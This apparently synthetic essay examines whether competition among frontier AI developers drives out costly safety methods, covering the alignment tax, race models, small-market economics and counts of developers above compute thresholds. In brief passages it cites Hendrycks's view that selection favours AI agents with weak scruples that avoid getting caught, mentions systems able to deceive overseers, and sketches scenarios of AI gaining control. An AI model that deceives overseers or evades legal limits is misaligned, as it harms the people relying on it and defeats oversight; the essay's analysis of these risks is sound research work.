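# How many developers are at the AI frontier, and how fast their capabilities spread

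## The argument that unsafe developers will win, and what it assumes about their number

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. A method that achieves this may also make a system weaker, slower to build or more expensive to run. Many alignment researchers think such a method is not a real solution, because developers who skip it will build a better system, or build it sooner, and displace the careful ones. This selection argument assumes that many developers can build frontier AI (AI at or near the highest capability anyone has reached), or soon will. If only a few companies can build it and everyone else is a year behind, a careful leader may have time to work on safety. Whether the argument applies to the period from 2023 to December 2026 therefore depends partly on how many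 developers were at the frontier and how fast the others caught up.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. An aligned AI system costs more than an unaligned one, in money, time or performance.
2. Developers differ in how much of that cost they will bear.
3. Those who bear it gain fewer customers, less revenue or less influence than rivals who don't.
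4. Many developers can build frontier AI, so a careless one is always close behind the careful ones.
5. No agreement or law holds all of them to the same standard.
6. Costly safety methods therefore disappear from the systems that matter, even if most developers would have liked to keep them.

The number of developers affects nearly every part of the argument at least a little, except the burden that safety places on a developer. Suppose each developer has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to skip a safety method, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* developers skips it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% for three developers, 41% for five and 96% for thirty. Real developers watch one another and answer to similar investors, so their choices are not independent, and the true figures could be higher or lower. The loss that a careful developer suffers also depends on whether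 a rival is close enough to take its customers. An agreement among four companies is presumably easier to reach and check than one among forty, although even two governments can fail to agree if they are hostile.

### What safety costs

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", for the extra money, developers' time and computing power needed to align an AI system, and for any performance lost by aligning it. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment. Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at the AI developer OpenAI, popularized it. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other extreme, aligning a system makes it useless, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

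Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can accept it, either because someone persuades them to or because they agree to together. Researchers can also reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding safe versions of the kinds developers already use. He worked mostly on reducing it. In 2017 he set a demanding standard, under which a method succeeds if the share of resources that goes to alignment shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful. "You can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques," he wrote, because by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems.

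He had another reason for the standard, which would hold even with a single developer. Researchers can tell fairly easily whether a method plausibly adds no overhead, but they find it very hard to predict how much a method will add if it does add some, so aiming for zero helps them judge their methods honestly. Christiano also didn't think that competition explained everything. In a 2018 interview he called competitive pressure, "in some sense", the only reason there is a problem, but added that even without competition people would still rush to deploy AI to become richer, and guessed that the problem might then be a third as large.

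In the same interview, Christiano predicted that there would probably be many developers, as the argument assumes. He thought it conceivable that the first developers of advanced AI would have a huge advantage and could take their time, but much more likely that they would work in a world full of AI "that's almost as good", with little time to spare.

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models (language models that write out their working before they answer), defines the tax precisely but narrowly, as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training (J₀) to afterwards (J₁). The tax is J₀ − J₁ if J₁ is lower than J₀, and zero otherwise.

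The results of such measurements are mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the one that made the model safer also led to a larger loss of general ability. In other studies, remedies reduced such losses, though a slight one remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of the loss to safety examples written by a human or another model in a style unlike that of the model being trained, and proposes rewriting them to match its style.

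On the other side, Anthropic reported in 2022 that training on human feedback lowered its smaller models' scores on many tests, but its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the same point with GPT-4, which OpenAI made both better aligned and far more useful than the underlying raw model. After reviewing several kinds of evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

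The first premise is weaker for today's models than the argument needs. But these experiments mostly concern models that refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions, and they provide little evidence about how far aligning a system able to deceive its overseers would set a developer back. They also measure performance, while delay may be the greater disadvantage. Yudkowsky has argued that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than a project cutting every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. This is a judgement based on space probes, secure operating systems and other engineering where failure is expensive, not a measurement, but it can be compared with developers' actual leads.

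Small amounts of extra work for the people who run the training matter too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the tax, alongside lost capability, and predicts that developers will adopt methods that are easy to implement and sacrifice little capability. It proposes adding synthetic text to the data developers already use to train a model, which requires no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

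### Competitive with whom?

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) made competitiveness a formal test for alignment proposals. It judged each proposal on four criteria, two about whether the resulting system would be aligned and two about competitiveness. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Training competitiveness is whether "a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead" could use the training method without losing all of that lead.

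That wording assumes a leader and at least one rival. The argument depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. If a safe method adds six months to development, a developer whose nearest rival is three months behind cannot use it and stay ahead, while one with a year's lead can use it and still be six months ahead. The number of developers matters here only because a long lead is less likely when there are many.

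Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, also explained why a safe but weak system is not enough. Building nothing is perfectly safe, but it leaves everyone else's AI as dangerous as before. A useful proposal has to yield a system strong enough to help with further alignment research, to serve as a model for others, or to give its owners a decisive advantage. Under the broader test in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, a proposal fails if "other AI systems that might exist in the world" would easily outcompete the system it produces. Because the test includes systems that "might" exist, a proposal can fail it against systems nobody can build yet.

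### Selection among developers and among their systems

The most literal version of the selection argument comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet these conditions without genes, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new agents by copying and modifying old ones, and useful agents find more buyers. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread fastest to have weak scruples, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it.

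He supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. If each member keeps its own trait, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how fast each member grows, and the bars mark averages. Take two developers of equal size, invented for the purpose. One spends 20% of its resources on safety and stays the same size; the other spends nothing and grows by half. Average spending, weighted by size, falls from 10% to 8%. Two developers are therefore enough for selection to begin, provided they differ in both safety and growth. With one developer, or with several that behave alike, the covariance is zero and nothing happens. Larger numbers chiefly make differences likelier. Formal models of AI races bring in more, such as what each developer knows about its rivals.

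Hendrycks also imagines a good outcome with a single developer. A trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival version, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. He calls this outcome highly improbable and instead expects many useful AIs to spread gradually.

His population, though, consists of AI agents, not companies. A handful of developers could supply millions of agents, which customers would then adapt to their own purposes with stricter or looser limits. Selection among these agents would continue even with few developers at the frontier, although those developers would decide how far customers could loosen the limits. An objection based on the number of developers is therefore relevant to whether safe training methods survive, but much less relevant to how people use the models afterwards.

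### Better, cheaper or sooner

Whether a few rivals are enough also depends on what they compete over. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (what it takes to build and run) and date (how soon someone can create it). A safety method can do well on one and badly on another. Kokotajlo guessed that training AI to have human values would reduce performance and raise costs only a little, but would take a long time to get right.

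He then imagined three futures. In the first, a system inside a single laboratory improves so fast that its owners gain control of events. Finishing first decides the outcome, so a project whose AI is twice as capable at half the price loses if it needs 100 days longer. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the world economy and nobody holds most of the power. Cost and performance decide the outcome there, and dates hardly matter. In the third, several powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the one with the most capable AI advisers wins.

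The selection argument works differently in a race to a single finish line than in a slow contest over cost and performance. In a race, one careless rival can ruin the outcome, so having few developers is little reassurance unless the leader is far ahead. In a slow contest, selection works through small advantages that add up. Kokotajlo's general worry is that "at least one" of the unaligned AIs will cut ethical corners and benefit from it. But he notes that the advantage may be small, in which case only very intense competition would eliminate the scrupulous AIs. Selection also takes time, during which many designs appear and small differences come to outweigh luck. He hopes for a moderate race, too fast for selection to remove everything people value but slow enough for alignment work to finish.

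### Agreements and other restraints

All of these arguments fail if developers can hold one another to an agreement. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on. Christiano thought society would be willing to make some sacrifice for alignment, but that a larger sacrifice would make agreement harder.

Recent accounts mostly restate the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which one company cuts its safety work, others match the cut, and all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same positions in the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as a way out, and cites the concern in OpenAI's own charter about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)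 lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the things that can change the outcome, and calls for evidence from the particular setting. A developer that skips safety may lose if customers pay for reliability or courts penalize its absence.

### Three claims inside one premise

"Many developers can build frontier AI" runs together three claims, and each could be true without the others.

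One question is how many developers have a model at or near the top today. The answer depends on the cut-off for "near", so a count means little without it.

The argument also depends on how fast capabilities spread. A frontier with three developers is not narrow in any useful sense if ten more reach the same level four months later. The relevant measure is the lag between the first model to reach a level of capability and a later developer's model reaching it. The leader has room to do safety work only if this lag is longer than the delay that work causes.

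The remaining claim is that latecomers can overtake the leader, not only copy it. A developer that learns mainly from a leader's published methods and its models' answers needs the leader to go first. If the leader pauses for safety work, the copier soon has little left to copy, and the leader keeps much of its lead. A developer with its own research and enough computing power keeps advancing and overtakes it. Copying can still cause harm, because the copier can reproduce the capability without the safeguards, and a model that is a year behind may still be dangerous. But the selection argument makes a different claim, which requires the careless developer to win.

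### Terms for testing the premise

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached so far. A model that leads the field one year can be ordinary the next, even if it hasn't changed.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers often estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute costs money and requires scarce chips, so it limits who can compete.

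An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. The developer no longer controls the copies, so users can retrain them, remove their safeguards and build on them without repeating the original training. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers and don't have access to the weights.

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers or written reasoning. This can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch.

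A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Any single benchmark makes a poor yardstick over several years, because models tend to reach its ceiling within one to three years of its release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows the statistics from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

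1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero, one far above it scores near 100%, and one exactly level with it scores half. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, from benchmarks that several models have taken. The smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family show how this works. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, solved 78% of a set of mock competition problems in mathematics but only 19% of FrontierMath, a harder set. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, solved 8% of FrontierMath.

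The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index first came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that AI agents could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Scores shift a little as new results come in, and a model needs at least four benchmark results to get one. Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, which is the index's most important weakness for comparing leaders with followers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

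## How few competitors are too few for selection: models and markets

Competition can drive out a safety method in two ways. Under selection, in the biologist's sense, careless developers grow while careful ones shrink or close. Under anticipation, a developer drops the method because it fears a rival, before it has lost any customers. Because selection needs time and a varied population, a frontier with only a few developers may be fairly safe from it. That frontier may still be very exposed to anticipation, which needs only one rival and can happen overnight.

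### Selection among a handful of firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a market can select among firms even if none of them knows what it is doing. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon all the remaining traffic is on that road. This works because there are enough travellers for somebody to pick the right road, whereas if there were only four, they might all run out of petrol.

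A firm also only has to do better than its actual competitors. As Alchian put it, the prize goes to the relatively fastest runner even if all the runners loaf. If the only four companies able to build frontier AI all bear similar safety costs, those costs don't put any of them at a disadvantage. This is a much easier test than Hubinger's, which requires a safe system to compete with other systems that "might" exist.

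Companies can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it did anything right, unless we know how many companies started.

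Population genetics has a related result: in small populations, chance outweighs weak selection. The Moran process, a standard model, shows how large the effect is. At each step one member of the population reproduces, with fitter members more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. If *i* of *N* members start with a trait that multiplies their fitness by *r*, the trait eventually takes over with probability

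(1 − r⁻ⁱ) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

Suppose half of all developers are careless and carelessness gives a 5% advantage. Carelessness then takes over in 92% of cases with 100 developers, but in only 52% with four, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

The analogy has limits. Five per cent is a weak advantage. If carelessness doubled a developer's fitness, it would take over in 80% of cases even with only four developers. Chance makes the outcome less predictable, but it doesn't protect careful developers. Companies, unlike genes, can also change strategy, buy one another, or live on investors' money through years of losses. Alchian saw imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and expected firms to copy whatever successful firms had in common. Developers could therefore copy either safety methods or neglect, depending on what the successful leader did.

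Hendrycks's use of the Price equation seems to conflict with this, because the equation can give a negative result with only two developers. But it measures the change in average safety, which may have causes unrelated to safety. With two developers, one lucky product can determine whether the average rises or falls.

The speed of selection depends on how much faster careless developers grow than careful ones. If a careful and a careless developer start at equal size and the careless one grows 10% a year faster, the careful one's share of their combined size takes 23 years to fall from a half to a tenth. If the careless one grows 50% a year faster, the fall takes about five and a half years. Selection is therefore slow compared with the pace of AI development unless skipping safety brings a very large advantage.

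### A race that the leader can lose by being careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams anticipate their rivals' choices, and later papers on AI races still build on it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

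A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore gains it nothing as long as

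s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can hold its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with 0.3, and the rival would prefer a 30% chance of success to losing. If the leader chooses 0.2, the rival would have to drop all precautions to win, which would guarantee a disaster. So the leader settles on 0.2, and the most capable team wins with an 80% chance of disaster, without any team having gone out of business.

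With enmity fixed, the number of teams matters here only because it affects the lead. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into n + 1 pieces of equal expected length. The lead is the piece between the top two teams, so its expected length is 1/(n + 1). With enmity 1, this is also the expected safety level, which is 1/3 for two teams, 1/6 for five and 1/11 for ten. The general formula in the paper gives the same values. The corresponding disaster risks are 67%, 83% and 91%. A single team would choose total safety, so adding a second team raises the risk by 67 percentage points, and adding eight more raises it by another 24.

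Those figures assume that cutting corners helps a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues let capability range from 0 to µ, while safety always ranges from 0 to 1. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, dropping them makes up only a tenth of that difference, so the alignment tax is small. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

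| Range of capability (µ) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | Only its own | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 10 | Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Only its own | 1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10 | Everyone's | 10% | 22% | 38% |

Going from two teams to ten raises the risk only slightly when safety requires large sacrifices (a high alignment tax), but nearly quadruples it when the sacrifices are small and capabilities are public. Whether there are many developers therefore matters most when the alignment tax is small, which seems closer to the situation with today's models.

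Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. If all capabilities are public, a leader takes risks whenever its nearest rival is close, but if each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams, which explains the odd result in the table that five teams can be safer than two.

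Enmity between teams affects the risk about as much as the number of teams does. With µ at 1 and public information, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk from 67% to 42%. Five teams with half the enmity run about the same risk as two fully hostile ones. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests building trust and sharing technology, and describes encouraging teams to merge as the most useful way to reduce their number.

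In the model, the race has a single finish line, and each team chooses its safety level once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the payoffs imply a disaster harms every team equally. A developer that expected to suffer more than others from its own accident would have more reason to be careful.

### Rivals who can respond to one another

Real developers can speed up, slow down and watch what others do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Even with only one opponent, participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also took the opponent's earlier choices into account. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain this behaviour.

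Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

If the danger is low, firms that start level cannot keep pacing permanently, because either would gain by racing ahead. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and fear of the disaster can hold both firms back without any formal agreement. In between, permanent pacing and permanent racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a firm slightly in the lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would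 then slow down too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival would keep racing regardless, the leader races as well, because it earns 1.5% more that way than by slowing down for a while (0.3448 against 0.3396, measured against its initial profit).

The two models give opposite results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safer when they don't know how close the race is. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they have no later chance to punish a team that cheats. Developers that release new AI models every few months are probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game, as long as nobody expects the next release to settle the race.

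With two firms, either outcome is possible. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated what happens as the number of firms grows. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

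Gan set the model up so that three racing labs take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. These are assumptions from a scenario, not estimates. He then changed the number of labs:

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One speed set jointly for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
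| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |

A single lab would face the same trade-off as labs that set their speed jointly, so the first row also describes a monopoly. Adding a second lab produces most of the increase, and adding a third produces much of the rest.

Gan's formula for how tempting it is to race explains the pattern. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

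N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the total value at stake. The N·r term grows with the number of labs because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The other term is the prize, which is zero for a monopolist because it has nobody to beat. With his numbers, the threshold is 0.25% a month for one lab, 5.0% for two, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

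The advantage of being first affects the risk as much as an extra competitor does. Halving that advantage lowers the risk with three labs to 49%, slightly below the risk with two labs in the original version. The result also depends on how the danger is divided among the labs. In the main version, adding a lab does not add danger if all the labs keep to the same speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race less hard as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises for up to five labs. Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

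### How many firms make a market competitive

The authors of these models chose the payoffs themselves. Studies of ordinary markets provide evidence about what real firms do, though mostly about prices.

In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), Bresnahan and Reiss studied doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 small towns, mostly county seats in the western United States. Each town was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people, so residents had little choice but to buy locally. Because profits are hard to observe, Bresnahan and Reiss estimated how many residents a town needs to support one firm, two firms and so on. Suppose a town needs 800 people to support one doctor. If it needs 1,600 to support two, the second doctor has not reduced what either earns per patient. If it needs 3,200, each doctor needs twice as many patients to break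 even, presumably because competition has reduced the profit on each patient.

In one version of their estimates, the number of residents needed per doctor's practice almost doubled (a factor of 1.98) when a second practice opened, rose by a further 10% with the third, and stayed the same with the fourth. For tyre dealers the factors were 1.85, 1.28 and 1.04. For plumbers they were close to 1 throughout, perhaps because even a lone plumber had little market power. In *Entry*, lecture slides for an MIT economics course, Ellison estimates that profit per customer fell by 40–50% when a second firm entered, in every trade except plumbing. He concludes that these markets had reached the competitive limit by the fourth firm.

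That may go too far. Bresnahan and Reiss also telephoned tyre dealers to ask for prices. The average was $54.90 in towns with one dealer, $55.70 with two, $54.40 with three, $51.60 with four and $52.00 with five. In the San Francisco Bay Area, which has many dealers, it was $45.60. After adjusting for brand and quality, they found that prices were lower in towns with three or more dealers, but they could not distinguish prices in towns with one dealer from those with two, or prices in towns with three from those with four or five. The fourth and fifth dealers therefore added little competition, even though prices in those towns were still well above the Bay Area's.

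Grant, Kesternich and colleagues showed in *Market Size and Competition* that the number of customers needed per firm is not a reliable measure of the strength of competition. Even in a standard textbook market, the ratio rises and then falls as firms enter. The tyre prices are therefore better evidence than the ratios, and they suggest that the important entrant is the third dealer.

Competition also depends on how similar the products are. Car dealers were an exception in the study because the fourth dealer in a town still increased competition noticeably. That dealer was typically the town's second General Motors dealer, and so the first to sell the same brand as another dealer there. By the same logic, two developers with interchangeable models may put more pressure on each other than four whose models suit different customers.

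Experiments on collusion address the separate question of how many competitors can restrain themselves without a binding agreement. Participants play firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. They all earn more if everyone holds back, but each is tempted to produce extra. In the simplest case, with straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit, a firm that breaks a perfect cartel of *n* firms multiplies its profit for that round by (n + 1)²/(4n). Cheating therefore raises that round's profit by 12.5% with two firms, 33% with three, 56% with four and 80% with five.

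Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran experimental Cournot markets with two to five firms. According to the review *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, they found more collusion with two firms than with four, and a later experiment replicated the result. The review also describes a study in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two, when participants could not communicate.

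Playing more rounds helps two firms collude, but apparently not larger groups. An earlier experiment found fierce competition in the first 25 to 50 rounds, then a slow drift towards collusion over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and found the same drift with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the level that theory predicts for firms that compete without cooperating.

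These studies suggest that three or four developers can compete intensely and will find it hard to coordinate on holding back. By this standard, a frontier of three to five companies is not especially narrow.

AI may be different because a frontier model can lose its lead in months, while a dentist's service changes little from year to year. Being first may therefore matter more than price. The experiments repeat the same round, so participants can punish a cheat in the next one. Developers would lack that option if they expected one system to decide the whole contest. On the other hand, executives can talk to each other, make public commitments and ask governments for rules. They also have a motive to cooperate that a cartel lacks, because they could all lose from a catastrophe. Price competition also need not weaken safety, since a company can cut its profit margin before it cuts its safety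 work, at least while it has a margin or patient investors.

### What a lead can pay for

A lead works like a budget of time that the leader can spend on safety. Take a leader four months ahead of a follower that does its own research and normally advances at the same speed. The leader can stop for four months, once, before the follower draws level. Or it can accept a safety method that slows its progress by a fifth. It then loses a fifth of a month every month, and the lead lasts

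4 / 0.2 = 20 months

In that time the leader makes 16 months' worth of progress and the follower makes 20, which closes the four-month gap. If the method halves the leader's speed, the lead lasts eight months. Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project needs at least 50% more time. That would reduce the leader to two-thirds of its speed at most, so the lead would last at most a year.

Small differences in speed change these figures a lot. If the leader would normally advance 10% faster than the follower, slowing by a fifth leaves it at 88% of the follower's speed, and a four-month lead lasts 33 months. Slowing by about 9% would not shrink the lead, because the leader would still match the follower's speed. If the follower would normally advance 10% faster than the leader, slowing by a fifth would end the lead in about 13 months.

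A leading developer can slow down for safety by as much as its lead over the nearest developer that would not slow down too. If the second-placed company adopts the same safety method, the limit is the leader's distance from the third. Additional developers therefore lower the limit only if they are both close to the leader and unwilling to slow down. The leader also has to know how large its lead is, which is hard to judge because rivals have unreleased models.

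A leader that uses its whole budget has no time left for a surprise, such as a serious flaw in its next system that takes three months to fix. Still, reaching the end of the budget does not mean ruin. In Gan's model, a one-year head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from a third to 55%, which suggests that losing a few months' lead may reduce a lab's chances much less than the word "race" implies. The length of the leaders' actual leads has to be measured.

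### Followers that copy and followers that overtake

The calculation assumes that the follower keeps advancing at its own speed whatever the leader does. A follower that can only copy behaves differently.

Suppose the follower's only source of progress is reproducing whatever the leader could do four months earlier. If the leader slows down by a fifth, the follower does the same four months later. The lag stays at four months however long the slowdown lasts, so the 20-month limit disappears. The gap in capability shrinks from four months' worth of normal progress to 3.2, but the follower never overtakes the leader.

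If the leader stops for a year, the copier catches up after four months and then waits, so the two are equal for the remaining eight. When the leader resumes, it moves ahead at once and regains its full lead after four months. It goes eight months without a superior product, which could be expensive, but it never falls behind.

Under these assumptions, even thirty copiers would not overtake the leader, but they could still make the selection argument work by undercutting its prices. A copier avoids most of the research costs and can charge less, so the leader may lose the income that pays for its safety work. By Alchian's criterion, a leader that stops making a profit eventually disappears, even if nobody has built anything better. If that happened, the copiers would have nothing new to copy, and the frontier would not advance until somebody else paid for the research.

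Very fast copying could reduce the pressure to race. Gan considered an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. No lab can then get ahead by moving faster, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, copying takes time and labs keep some of their research private, so a leader with a few months' advantage still has a reason to race.

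Copiers may also become innovators by accident. Alchian observed that firms trying to imitate a successful rival sometimes make mistakes that work better than what they were copying. Whether a distilled model can surpass the model it copies is a separate, empirical question.

Most real followers probably combine copying with some research of their own. Suppose a follower is four months behind and would advance at 30% of the leader's normal speed once it had nothing left to copy. If the leader stopped for a year, the follower would catch up after about four months and be 2.4 months ahead by the end. But if the leader only slowed down, it would stay ahead indefinitely as long as it kept above 30% of its normal speed. Yudkowsky's careful project, at two-thirds speed, would therefore stay ahead of this follower. A rival could overtake it only if the rival's own research advanced at more than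 two-thirds of the leader's normal speed.

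## Counting the developers at the frontier

In late 2026 the number of developers at the AI frontier was anywhere from two to thirteen, depending on the definition. The frontier can be defined by the size of a developer's training runs, its models' test scores or its sales. These definitions give different counts because a large training run doesn't always produce a high-scoring model, and high-scoring models don't always sell well.

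### Developers above a compute threshold

The simplest method is to count the developers that have trained a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above it, from twelve developers. Five were large American developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The others were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Inflection, France's Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). At the end of 2023 only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had passed the threshold. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, probably became the thirteenth with Qwen3-Max in September 2025.

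These figures are rough. Many developers publish too little for anyone to calculate their training compute directly, so Epoch AI often inferred it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Individual estimates can also change substantially. In mid-2025 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but by May 2026 its estimate was 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times as high.

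The threshold also gives some odd results. Aramco passes it, while DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap reasoning model alarmed investors in January 2025, apparently does not. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, its main model of April 2026, with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Yet V4 Pro scored about 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), almost level with GPT-5, which had led the index eight months earlier.

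Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would exceed the next threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so. Past trends implied about ten such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Projections for the start of 2027 ranged from about ten in a pessimistic scenario to about 80 in an optimistic one. These are counts of models, not developers, and all versions built on one training run count as one model.

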